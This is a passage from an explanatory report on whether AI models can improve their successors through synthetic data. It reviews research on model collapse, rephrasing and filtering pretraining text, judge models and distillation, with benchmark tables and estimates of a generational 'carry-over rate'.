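| None | 1,000 times |
| 10% | 5.2 times |
| 25% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times |
| 100% | the same |

Including some human text in the training data prevents collapse, but later models never beat the first as long as the dataset stays the same size. If the dataset grows without limit and the human share stays constant, the error falls to zero, even if nobody separates the human text from the model output. Without new human text, later models cannot beat the first, even if the dataset grows or data from earlier rounds is kept. Reusing old human text does not change this, because the first model has already learned from it.

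Bakshi and Chakraborty also ran a small test with a language model trained on film plots. The models collapsed when they learned only from synthetic plots. They improved over the rounds in only one setup, which mixed in new human-written plots.

Self-improvement through model output may still be possible, because real training methods extract only part of what a corpus contains. A model that works out the consequences of what it has read, and writes them down, could help its successor without adding any new facts about the world. A more general theorem in the same paper states that any estimate based on data containing no new information about the real world can be matched by some estimate based on the original data alone, but it guarantees only that such an estimate exists. Bakshi and Chakraborty note that the theorem does not make a given training method work as well on the original data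 as on the new data.

Other theoretical work is mixed. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes a proof that with as little as 0.1% synthetic data, adding more data can stop reducing a model's error. This is much milder than a steady decline in the model. Such an error floor appears if part of the data always contains the same mistakes. In Bakshi and Chakraborty's setting, the floor can disappear because the generator improves from round to round. In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived exponential growth in error when real data is too scarce, and proposed that models check their own output as a remedy. According to *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, generations of simple networks that learn from generated data can, in theory, settle on a stable, structured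 dataset.

Chatbots and blocked crawlers may reduce the supply of new human text, as the previous section described. In these models, that reduction is a more serious threat than the growth of AI text, which a developer can dilute with old data.

### Starting from a capable model

Most of the language models in these experiments were tiny, and a better model might lose less or even improve. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested this with two versions of OLMo 2, an open model that performs well on standard benchmarks. They had each model write a billion tokens of text, continued its pretraining on that text, and repeated the process twice more. The models wrote either with no prompt or after a few tokens from their original corpus. The average scores on six benchmarks were:

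| Model and prompt | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, no prompt | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7 billion parameters, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13 billion parameters, no prompt | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13 billion parameters, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

The decline was small but steady, and the larger model lost more than the smaller one. As a control, the team continued pretraining on a billion tokens from a curated corpus. The smaller model's average rose to 60.6 and the larger one's stayed at 65.3, so the training settings did not cause the decline.

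Nakamura and colleagues tried to improve the method by filtering the generated text according to how predictable it was, but no model trained on the filtered text beat the starting model. The quality of the text may explain the decline better than a lack of variety, since variety had no consistent relationship with the scores. When GPT-4o compared unprompted samples from the smaller model with samples from the original corpus, it rated the model's text better in 10.8% of cases in the first round and 1.4% by the third.

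They concluded that the self-improvement other researchers report comes from carefully designed methods that bring in "external intelligence". This is plausible, but they did not test such a method.

Average scores can also hide changes in what a model is good at. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that repeated training on instructions and answers led to a "polarization of competence" instead of a uniform decline. A model's average score could therefore stay respectable while its weak areas got worse.

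### Models that learn from each other

On the real web, many models learn from each other's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) treats this as a network with an arrow from each source of data to each model that learns from it. Some sources are stable, such as human text or a model that no one updates. In this analysis, a model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from a model that has no path back to a stable source. Having some human data of its own does not necessarily protect it. A company could keep its archive of human text and still absorb growing errors from another company's model that trains only on its own output. This probably doesn't describe the leading developers today, since they all use human data.

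The largest supplier of text might also pull every other model toward its own style. Liu and Han (2026) tested this in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, using eight open models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. In each generation, all eight wrote text for a shared pool of 2,100 passages, and the team fine-tuned a fresh copy of each model on the whole pool. The models contributed equally in some runs, while in others Microsoft's Phi-2 wrote 28%, 50% or 90% of the pool.

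The models drifted toward the same style. When they contributed equally to the pool, common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per 1,000 words in five generations. Phi-2 slowed this drift but did not pull the others toward its own writing, even when it wrote 90% of the pool. After five generations, they had drifted only about as far as the equal-share group had in two or three. Phi-2 changed little in those runs, so most of the pool stayed close to the original style. The drift did not slow when a Qwen model wrote half the pool.

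Human text also slowed the drift. The models drifted 20% less when human text made up a quarter of the pool, and 42% less when it made up half, than they did when Phi-2 wrote half the pool. Each figure comes from a single run.

The direction of the drift came from the researchers' settings. They had penalized the models for reusing words, and "the" and "of" are among the most reused words in English. Without the penalties, these words became more common over the generations, and the models began to repeat themselves. The experiment is therefore better evidence that shared habits can build up across models than that AI text will drift in any particular direction.

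### What this implies for the carry-over rate

Bakshi and Chakraborty's rule gives something close to the carry-over rate *r* if capability means closeness to human text, so that a lower error counts as a gain. When the model that writes the synthetic data improves in this sense, about (1 − α)² of the improvement reaches the next model, where 1 − α is the share of training data written by models. If models write a quarter of the data, this is about 6%. They would have to write 55% of it for *r* to reach 0.3.

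With no new human text, the carry-over rate *r* is almost 1, but the models don't improve. The first model trained on synthetic data is worse than its predecessor, and a high *r* carries losses forward as well as gains. Each later generation loses nearly as much as the one before, which is why the error in regression rises in a straight line when synthetic data replaces the earlier data. A high *r* helps only if something else makes the models better first.

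Closeness to human text is also a poor measure of what forecasters care about. By that measure, the best generator is one that writes exactly like people, and a model that solved problems nobody had solved would score no higher for doing so. Collapse theory can therefore explain how models lose what they learned from human data, but it is little help in predicting whether they can go beyond it.

Nakamura and colleagues measured ability more directly, but their results can't be used to determine *r* either. Each model learned from its own text, so the generator and the student changed together. The larger model lost more ability, but that doesn't mean its text was worse for training. To find out, they would have had to train the smaller model on the larger one's text and compare the result with training it on its own text.

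Almost none of these experiments gave a model better material than it could easily produce itself. They did not use a stronger teacher, extra effort on each answer, or selection of the best outputs, apart from the simple predictability filter. Training loops at the leading companies can include all three, along with a large stock of human text. The experiments show that a model does not get stronger from unselected output, whether its own or that of equally capable models, and that keeping human data limits the damage, but they do not show how much a better generator would add.

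Liu and Han's experiment with Phi-2 comes closest to the right design, because they changed which model wrote most of the pool and kept the students the same. But they chose Phi-2 for its unusual style rather than its ability, and they measured how the students' writing changed without testing whether the students got better at anything.

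## Using models to rewrite and select pretraining text

Developers who deliberately create pretraining text try to give a model something better to learn from than its own ordinary output. They do this partly because the leading companies now have the resources to train on more good text than people have written. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) cites earlier research which found that repeating the same text helps less and less after about four passes. Rewriting a page presents the same content in a new form. Developers also use models to decide which pages to keep. These methods strengthen the loop from one model to the next only if stronger models are better at rewriting or selecting text.

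### How developers recast a web page

*BeyondWeb*, a blog post by Datology AI, a company that sells data curation, describes two ways to produce pretraining text with a model. In the generator-driven approach, a developer gives a large model a topic, and the model writes a textbook chapter or a story from what it learned in training. Microsoft used this approach for its early Phi models, and Hugging Face used it for Cosmopedia, a public corpus of over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories. In source rephrasing, the developer gives the model an existing web page and asks it to rewrite the content in another form. The post describes rephrasing as the dominant approach by 2025 and names Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models that benefited from it or made heavy use of it.

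To rephrase a corpus, a developer writes a prompt, which is a set of instructions such as "turn this document into a step-by-step tutorial", and runs a generator with that prompt on millions of pages. Here is an invented page with two rewritten versions:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original page | HOME > BLOG > BREAD. Day 3 and my starter is still flat lol. Kitchen is 16 °C, Anna says they like it warmer. Put it on top of the fridge and it doubled in 5 hrs!! Share this post (14 comments) |
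| Question and answer | Why might a sourdough starter fail to rise? It may be too cold. One starter stayed flat for three days in a kitchen at 16 °C, then doubled in five hours in a warmer spot. |
| Worked problem | A starter doubles in volume every 5 hours. How much will 100 ml become in 10 hours? After 5 hours there are 200 ml, and after 10 hours there are 400 ml. |

The question-and-answer version keeps the facts and drops the clutter. The worked problem adds a calculation that was not on the page and assumes that the starter keeps doubling, which a real one would not do for long. So even when rephrasing, the generator can add new material, including mistakes.

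The developer then mixes the rewritten text with ordinary web text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models to find out how much this helps. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text. But with large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone.

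### Whether a larger generator writes better training text

The most direct evidence comes from *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, a study led by Hugging Face (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had models of different sizes rewrite the same web pages with the same prompt. In each experiment, they mixed about 10.5 billion tokens of rewritten text with an equal amount of high-quality web text, trained a student model on the mix, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, reading, reasoning and math.

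Their main generators were Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. With the prompt that turns pages into worked math problems, the students scored as follows:

| Student's parameters | 270M generator | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
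| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |
| Average | 13.24 | 15.07 | 14.50 | 14.91 | 14.67 |

The smallest generator was clearly too weak. Increasing the generator's size from 270 million to 1 billion parameters raised the largest student's score by 2.46 points, but increasing it further to 27 billion lowered the score by 0.16. A difference that small could be due to chance, because repeating a run with a different random seed changed scores by 0.16 to 0.49 points. The jump in the 2.9-billion student's score between the 4-billion and 12-billion generators is well outside that range, but it doesn't fit any steady trend.

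The results give one hint that larger generators might help larger students. The 27-billion-parameter generator did worse than the 1-billion one by 0.64 points with the smallest student, 0.55 and 0.25 with the next two, and 0.16 with the largest. If that trend continued, a student much larger than 6.2 billion parameters would gain from the larger generator. But most of these differences are close to the noise, so the trend is only a reason to repeat the experiment at a larger scale.

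The prompt mattered much more. With the 1-billion-parameter Gemma generator and a 1.2-billion-parameter student, scores ranged from 11.81 to 15.31 across prompts. A student trained only on DCLM, a well-filtered public web corpus, scored 13.77. Prompts that produced worked problems, tables, question lists and tutorials all beat that score, but the prompt for Wikipedia-style paraphrases did not.

Part of this advantage may come from the rewritten text resembling the tests in format. Training on text rewritten as tables raised scores on one reading test by 18.72 points over DCLM, but lowered them on a test of common-sense reasoning. Niklaus and colleagues warn that text resembling the benchmarks can raise scores without being better training data in general. If much of the benefit comes from this resemblance, that would help explain why a small generator can supply it, since putting a page into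 a table takes little intelligence.

Students' scores differed more between generators of about the same size than between generators of different sizes. Averaged over four prompts, students trained on text from SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model made by Hugging Face, scored 16.55, while those trained on text from a Qwen 3 model of the same size scored 14.49. Qwen 3 followed the instructions better. All of its math samples that the team examined had a problem and a solution, whereas only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. But Qwen 3's text was monotonous, with 7,619 of 10,000 samples beginning in exactly the same way. The team attributes SmolLM2's advantage to its more varied text and its earlier training on rewriting tasks.

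Yu and Xiong took the idea of training a small model for the job further. They used reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter generator to produce text that was well written, faithful to the source and useful to the student model at its current stage of training. When the student stopped improving, they trained the generator again to concentrate on what the student had not yet learned. The generated text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens of fresh web text as simple repetition was. The largest student had only 2 billion parameters, but the improvement did not depend on a large generator. A stronger model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, contributed indirectly by labeling 10,000 examples, which the team used to train the model that checked whether some of the rewrites were faithful.

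### The exception and the dispute with REWIRE

Larger generators did give better results with one prompt, which came from REWIRE, an earlier project to rescue poor web pages. Under this prompt, the generator has to act as an expert, reason about the document's purpose, plan an improved version, and then write it in the original author's voice. The 270-million, 1-billion and 4-billion generators gave scores of 13.29, 13.72 and 14.58. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that the smaller models could not reliably follow so many steps.

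REWIRE's developers used Llama 3.3 70B and, according to Niklaus and colleagues, claimed that successful rewriting requires large models. The two groups may both be right about their own prompts. A complicated prompt needs a more capable generator, but a developer can choose a simpler prompt. The simpler prompt also did better in Niklaus and colleagues' study, where the 1-billion-parameter generator scored 15.31 with the math prompt and the 4-billion-parameter generator scored 14.58 with REWIRE's. With most prompts, a 12-billion-parameter generator had no consistent advantage over a 1-billion-parameter one, whether the source pages were good or poor.

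Another reason to use small generators is that they need less computing. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to build FinePhrase, a public corpus of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 hours of computing on high-end chips. REWIRE's 400 billion tokens took about 352,000 hours. A developer with a fixed amount of computing could therefore use the small model to rewrite far more pages, or to rewrite each page in many ways.

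The exception still matters because, if each new tier of model can follow prompts that the tier below could not, developers might keep finding better ways to rewrite text, and the size of generator worth using would keep rising. This is the best argument that rewriting could pass the strongest models' gains on to later models. The argument holds only if the harder prompts produce better training text than the easy ones, and REWIRE's prompt did not.

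### The same question in other studies

Two other groups also found that larger generators soon stopped helping, although at different sizes. *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Datology AI's post, reports an experiment in which Llama models of three sizes each rewrote the same 10 billion tokens, and a 1-billion-parameter student trained on the rewritten and original text together. The student averaged 45.5% on 14 benchmarks without any rewriting, 47.3% with a 1-billion generator, 48.8% with a 3-billion one and 49.2% with an 8-billion one. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, text from an 8-billion Llama model was consistently better than text from a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion model did no better, and its text was consistently worse when the task was to rewrite pages in clear, well-organized English.

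Improvement stopped at a model size of about 1 billion parameters in one study, 3 billion in another and 8 billion in the third. The studies used different prompts and measures. The Gemma models in the first study were also newer than the Llama models in the other two, and so may have been more capable for their size. Kang and colleagues measured only loss on existing text, which would not show whether a student had become better at solving problems.

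The evidence on Nemotron-CC, a corpus from the chip company Nvidia that includes about 2 trillion tokens of rephrased text, is less direct. Niklaus and colleagues ran its five prompts through their 1-billion-parameter generator. Only the prompt that produces varied questions and answers beat DCLM, scoring 14.58, while the other four scored between 11.81 and 13.17. In tests by Maini and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter student scored 61.1% with Nemotron-CC's best synthetic text and 63.7% with *BeyondWeb*'s. The gap shows that some recipes for synthetic text work better than others, but these two differ in their sources and prompts as well as their generators. The comparison is also a company's test of its own product, *BeyondWeb*.

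Maini and colleagues' comparison of four model families allows a rough estimate of the carry-over rate *r*, because they report the generators' own benchmark scores:

| Generator | Generator's own average | Average of the student trained on its text |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 59.6% | 49.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 66.0% | 48.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 66.6% | 49.5% |

The weakest generator produced the best training text. A straight line fitted to these four pairs has a slope of about −0.07, so a generator 10 points stronger would make the student 0.7 points weaker. With only four models, we can't distinguish this slope from zero. It is still an estimate of how the student's strength changes with the generator's, because the source pages, the prompt and the student stayed the same while the generator changed. All four generators were good enough to rewrite a web page,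 so the estimate doesn't apply to models below that level. We also can't extend it to today's strongest models, which none of these studies used as generators.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Maini and colleagues attribute the pattern to where the knowledge comes from. When a model rewrites a page about volcanoes, the page supplies the facts, and the generator only has to understand them and present them well. Once it can do that reliably, knowing more about volcanoes adds little. When a model writes about volcanoes from memory, its own knowledge limits what the student can learn, so a stronger generator should help more.

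The first half of this explanation fits the experiments above. The second half is plausible, but there is less evidence for it. Kang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write textbook chapters from keywords and outlines. Models trained only on these chapters had notably higher loss than models trained on web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks eventually did better than web text alone, but one with two-thirds did worse. For rephrased text, the two proportions gave similar results. Text that a model writes from memory therefore seems useful only in smaller proportions, but the team did not repeat the test with a stronger model writing the textbooks.

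Maini and colleagues' own comparison gives little support to the idea that a larger model's knowledge makes its text better for training. Mixtral 8x7B drew on its own knowledge to write Cosmopedia, while a much smaller 8-billion-parameter model only summarized web pages. Models trained on either kind of text scored about 47%. The result might differ for subjects that the web covers badly, which general benchmarks rarely test.

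In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a case between the two approaches. Their generator starts from a real document but writes a new one on a related theme, so it has to supply much of the content. They first pretrained a model with 3 billion parameters on a limited corpus. They then found pairs of similar documents in that corpus and trained the model to write the second document when given the first. The model then wrote a large number of new documents, and they trained a fresh model of the same size on the real and synthetic text together.

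The new model did better even though no stronger model supplied any of the text. In the smaller experiment, the team had 10 billion tokens of real text and trained each model on 200 billion tokens. A model that saw the real text 20 times averaged 49.49% on question-answering tests. Replacing some of the repeated text with 75 billion synthetic tokens added 2.17 points. A model with 20 times as much real text gained 5.09 points, so the synthetic text provided 42% of the benefit of the extra real text. With five times as much real text and training, the gain from synthetic text fell to 0.74 points, but its share of the benefit rose to 49%.

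This improvement came not from new facts but from information already in the corpus, which fits the earlier suggestion that ordinary training leaves part of a corpus unused. Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining treats each document separately and so misses what related documents have in common. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), presents the method as a way for a model to improve its own pretraining when the supply of human text is fixed. The experiment covers one round of improvement, and a second would start from the same human text, with less left to learn from it.

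The stronger generator wrote more accurately. In the smaller experiment, 15.1% of the synthetic documents contained factual errors and 25.6% were unrelated to their source document. A generator trained on more text reduced those rates to 8.7% and 7.8%. Among real documents, 1.8% contained factual errors. This supports the view that a generator's strength matters more when it has to supply the content. However, the team did not train the same student on both generators' text, so we can't tell how much the extra accuracy helped. Even the less accurate text was better for training than repeating the real documents more times.

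### A strong model as judge and annotator

A strong model can also contribute by judging text that another model writes. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Self-Improving Pretraining, in which a finished model helps pretrain a new one, the student. The method splits web text into pieces of 128 tokens. The student writes several possible versions of the next piece, and the finished model compares them. In some experiments, it also compares them with the original piece or a rewritten version. Training then makes the student more likely to produce the preferred version. The researchers intend the finished model from each round to help pretrain the student in the next.

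In the main test of writing quality, the helper was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, and the student was a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion. The student's average on standard benchmarks rose from 47.6 to 50.8, whereas ordinary further pretraining lowered it to 46.8. GPT-OSS-120B also rated the trained student's writing above the original model's in 86.3% of comparisons. The benchmark result is more reliable, because GPT-OSS-120B also judged the writing during training and the student may have learned to produce what that particular model rates highly.

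Tan and colleagues also replaced the 120-billion judge with an 8-billion one that they had trained for the task. With the smaller judge, the student's benchmark average fell from 51.1 to 49.6 and its win rate from 84.3% to 72.1%. The large judge had no special training, so the two differed in more than size. Even so, the more capable model produced the better result, unlike in most of the rewriting experiments. This fits the explanation about knowledge. A model can rewrite a page using what the page contains, but it often needs outside knowledge to decide which of two continuations is more accurate.

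In another experiment, GPT-OSS-120B inserted "thoughts" into web text and math documents to spell out reasoning that the writers had skipped. The team trained Llama-3-8B on this text, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, before giving it ordinary training on math problems. It averaged 38% on five difficult reasoning benchmarks, compared with 12% for a model that had only the math training. GPT-OSS-120B's ability should matter here because it had to supply the missing reasoning, but the team did not try a weaker model on the same documents.

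In both experiments, the helper was far larger than the student. The experiments therefore show that a strong model can improve a weaker model's pretraining, but not that it can help produce a successor stronger than itself. Some of the benefit may simply be distillation.

### Choosing pages

Comparing several versions of every piece of text makes pretraining much slower. Having a model rate web pages before training begins takes less compute, but rating a whole web crawl this way would still take too much. Developers instead have a large model rate a sample of pages, then train a small program, called a classifier, to predict the ratings. The classifier can score billions of pages with little compute, and the developers keep those with high scores.

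To build FineWeb-Edu, an educational version of its FineWeb corpus, Hugging Face had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a classifier on those ratings to select pages. Meta used Llama 2 to produce training data for the quality classifiers that selected text for Llama 3.

Selecting pages by such ratings can make a large difference. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, a student trained on pages with scores of 4 or 5 averaged 11.82, while one trained on pages with scores of 0 or 1 averaged 8.83. This 3-point gap is larger than the gain from most of their rewriting prompts.

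A stronger rater would not necessarily add much more. None of these studies compared corpora chosen by raters of different strength. The method also transfers very little of the rater's knowledge, since the rater gives each page in the sample a single score and a small classifier then predicts scores for all the other pages.

The value of filtering also depends on how much computing power a developer has. With limited power, it makes sense to train on only the best pages. With more, the developer can train on those pages many times, and the discarded ones become useful because they contain something new. Mohri and colleagues found that their large models learned more from unfiltered web text than from filtered versions. They estimated that a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would become a better choice than the 13% of it kept by a common set of filters once training used about 10^30 arithmetic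 operations.

That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs, 5 × 10^26 operations, and 10 times a forecast they cite for 2030, so good filters still help for now. The estimate is uncertain because it extends a trend from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a corpus 24,000 times larger. If the trend holds, better filtering speeds up progress for some years but contributes less to *r* as training runs grow.

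Developers can rewrite poor pages instead of discarding them or training on them unchanged. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality corpus with rewritten versions of pages rated 0 or 1, the student's score rose from 11.82 to 12.99. Maini and colleagues also found that rewritten poor pages helped, but rewritten good pages helped slightly more, even though the student had already seen the originals. Mohri and colleagues did not test synthetic text, but they suggest that if poor pages contain information that the good ones lack, synthetic text may only delay the point at which unfiltered text becomes the better choice. If poor pages help mainly by keeping a model from memorizing a small corpus, synthetic text could do that better, and developers would have no reason to return to unfiltered pages.

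## Distillation: what a student gains from a stronger teacher

Small models often rewrite web pages as usefully as large ones. A model's strength should matter more in distillation, because the teacher supplies the content itself, as answers, reasoning or next-token probabilities. But the student also has to be able to learn that content.

### Three ways to learn from a teacher

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name. Its experiments included networks that classify images of handwritten digits. An ordinary training label records only that an image shows a 2. A trained network also assigns a probability to every wrong answer, and these probabilities indicate what else the image resembles. For example, they can show that one 2 looks slightly like a 3 and another slightly like a 7. A network may give a photo of a BMW only a tiny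 chance of showing a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times higher than the chance it gives to a carrot.

The network first computes a score for each possible answer, called a logit. It then converts the logits *z* into probabilities *q* using a temperature *T*, which is normally 1:

*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

For three answers with logits of 4, 2 and 0, the student's training targets would be:

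| Target | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher at temperature 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Teacher at temperature 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

If a question has possible answers A, B and C, the label identifies A as correct, while the teacher's probabilities also show how much more plausible a mistake B is than C. At temperature 1, the small probabilities have little effect on training, especially when a confident teacher assigns wrong answers a probability of one in a million. A higher temperature makes these probabilities large enough for the student to learn from. The student trains at the same higher temperature, then runs at temperature 1 after training.

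In Hinton and colleagues' test on digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, the student, made 146. The student made only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. The team then removed every 3 from the student's training images, but the student still learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits. After the team adjusted a single setting that had made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

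For a language model, the possible answers are all the tokens in its vocabulary, and the teacher gives each one a probability at every position in a text. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that a temperature of 1 gave the best students in this setting.

The developer can also have the teacher write answers and train the student to predict them like any other text. This doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so it works even with a rival company's model, which has led to disputes. But the student then learns from only one token at each position instead of the full range of alternatives. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student trained only on its teacher's most probable token became overconfident, while one trained on the full probabilities did not.

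Both methods train the student on text it did not write. In use, the student has to continue from its own words, including its own mistakes. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student attempt a task while the teacher scores each token of the attempt. The textbook-style overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits an early version to Agarwal and colleagues in 2024. According to *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the standard objective amounts to giving each token this reward:

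reward = log (teacher's probability for the token / student's probability for the token)

Suppose the student takes a wrong step in a proof after assigning it a probability of 0.5. If the teacher assigns that step 0.05, the reward is about −2.3, and training makes the step less likely. If the teacher assigns it 0.9, the reward is about +0.6. Each token gets its own reward, whereas reinforcement learning based on the final answer gives one reward for the whole attempt.

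### How much a better teacher helps

Busbridge and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teachers' full probabilities. The team fitted a formula for the student's loss *L*ₛ (lower is better):

*L*ₛ = *L*ₜ + *L*ₜ^(−*c*₀) × [1 + (*L*ₜ / (*d* × *L*₀))^(1/*f*)]^(−*c*₁*f*) × (*A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β)^γ

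*L*ₜ is the teacher's loss, *N* is the number of parameters in the student, and *D* is the number of tokens the student learns from. *L*₀ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on *D* tokens. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the experiments.

The student's loss is thus the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The last factor shrinks the penalty when the student is larger or trains for longer. The two factors before it make the penalty grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Beyond some point, the penalty grows faster than the teacher's loss falls, so a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

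Each student therefore has an optimal teacher strength, which is higher for larger students. The carry-over rate *r* is positive for teachers below this strength, zero at it and negative above it. If teachers improve over the generations while students stay the same size, *r* eventually becomes negative, but it can stay positive if the students grow too.

Distillation beat ordinary training only when two conditions held. First, the student's training had to stay below a certain amount of data or compute, which rises with the student's size. With enough data, ordinary training always matched distillation. Second, the teacher had to exist already or have other uses, because training a teacher for a single student took more compute than it saved.

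These conditions suit a company that wants a cheap version of a model it already has, but are less favorable to one training its strongest model yet. In one set of experiments, a student with 198 million parameters did better with every teacher than with ordinary training, but a student with 1.82 billion did better only with teachers trained on the largest of four compute budgets. A student meant to surpass every existing model may have no teacher good enough to make distillation worthwhile in pretraining. However, the formula describes how well models predict web text, and a teacher may be able to pass on more when teaching reasoning.

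### A strong teacher compared with practice

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 is a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, which learned mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek used it to produce 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned smaller open models on them, with no reinforcement learning. For comparison, it also put a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher. The percentages of problems solved were:

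| Model | AIME 2024 (math) | MATH-500 (math) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 itself | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Distillation closed between 43% and 78% of the gap between the 32-billion-parameter model's score in the first row and R1's score, depending on the test. Smaller students gained less. On AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5 and a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve a 7-billion-parameter model's performance on AIME problems. A small model can apparently learn some reasoning from a teacher's examples that it would not have found through reinforcement learning alone.

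The result is good evidence that a student can learn a great deal from a strong teacher, but it does not determine *r*, because DeepSeek did not repeat the distillation with a weaker teacher. The comparison also leaves out the cost of making R1. No distilled model scored above R1 on these four tests. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

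### When the strongest teacher is not the best

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and trained five small students on the answers. Within a model family, the larger model was often the worse teacher. Answers from Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 generally produced better students than those from the 27-billion version, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was a better teacher than the 405-billion version.

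GPT-4 did worst of the seven teachers in one comparison, but that result is weak evidence of its ability. A GPT model judged the students' answers, and Xu and colleagues suspected that it gave higher scores to the longer answers that students of other teachers had learned to write. They explained the broader pattern by compatibility. A teacher's answers may be too hard for a student to learn from, as a college textbook may be for a primary school pupil. Students also tended to learn more from teachers in their own model family.

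If the student's limits are the cause, larger students should gain from larger teachers. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested this using 7,500 math problems with solutions by either a 72-billion or a 3-billion Qwen model. The students' average scores on five math tests were:

| Student's parameters | 72B teacher | 3B teacher | Difference |
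|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16.9 | 20.4 | −3.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.2 | 33.0 | −0.8 |
| 3 billion | 39.7 | 39.4 | +0.3 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 42.3 | +6.6 |
| 14 billion | 52.9 | 49.9 | +3.0 |
| 32 billion | 59.5 | 53.0 | +6.5 |

Some of the tests are short, so differences of a point or less mean little. But the direction is clear, and Llama students also went from a loss at 1 billion parameters to a gain at 70 billion. Similarly, long, self-correcting solutions lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter student's score by about 7 points compared with short ones, but raised the 32-billion-parameter student's by nearly 14.

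This experiment gives a positive *r* for every student above 3 billion parameters, unlike the rewriting experiments. A successor to a leading model would be far larger than that, so the failures of tiny students are weak evidence against compounding.

A 3-billion-parameter student that gained little from either teacher's solutions alone did better when trained on a mix of the two. It averaged 45.8 when the large teacher wrote a fifth of the solutions and the small teacher wrote the rest.

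Size doesn't explain every case in which a stronger teacher produces a worse student. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen students, each on 31,600 examples from a different teacher. QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, produced a better student than DeepSeek-R1 did, by 1.9 points with code questions and 2.6 with math questions, even though R1 was stronger on average and led by 23 points on one science test. A third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, produced much worse students than either, so weaker teachers aren't better in general. QwQ may have had an advantage because it came from the same model family as the student.

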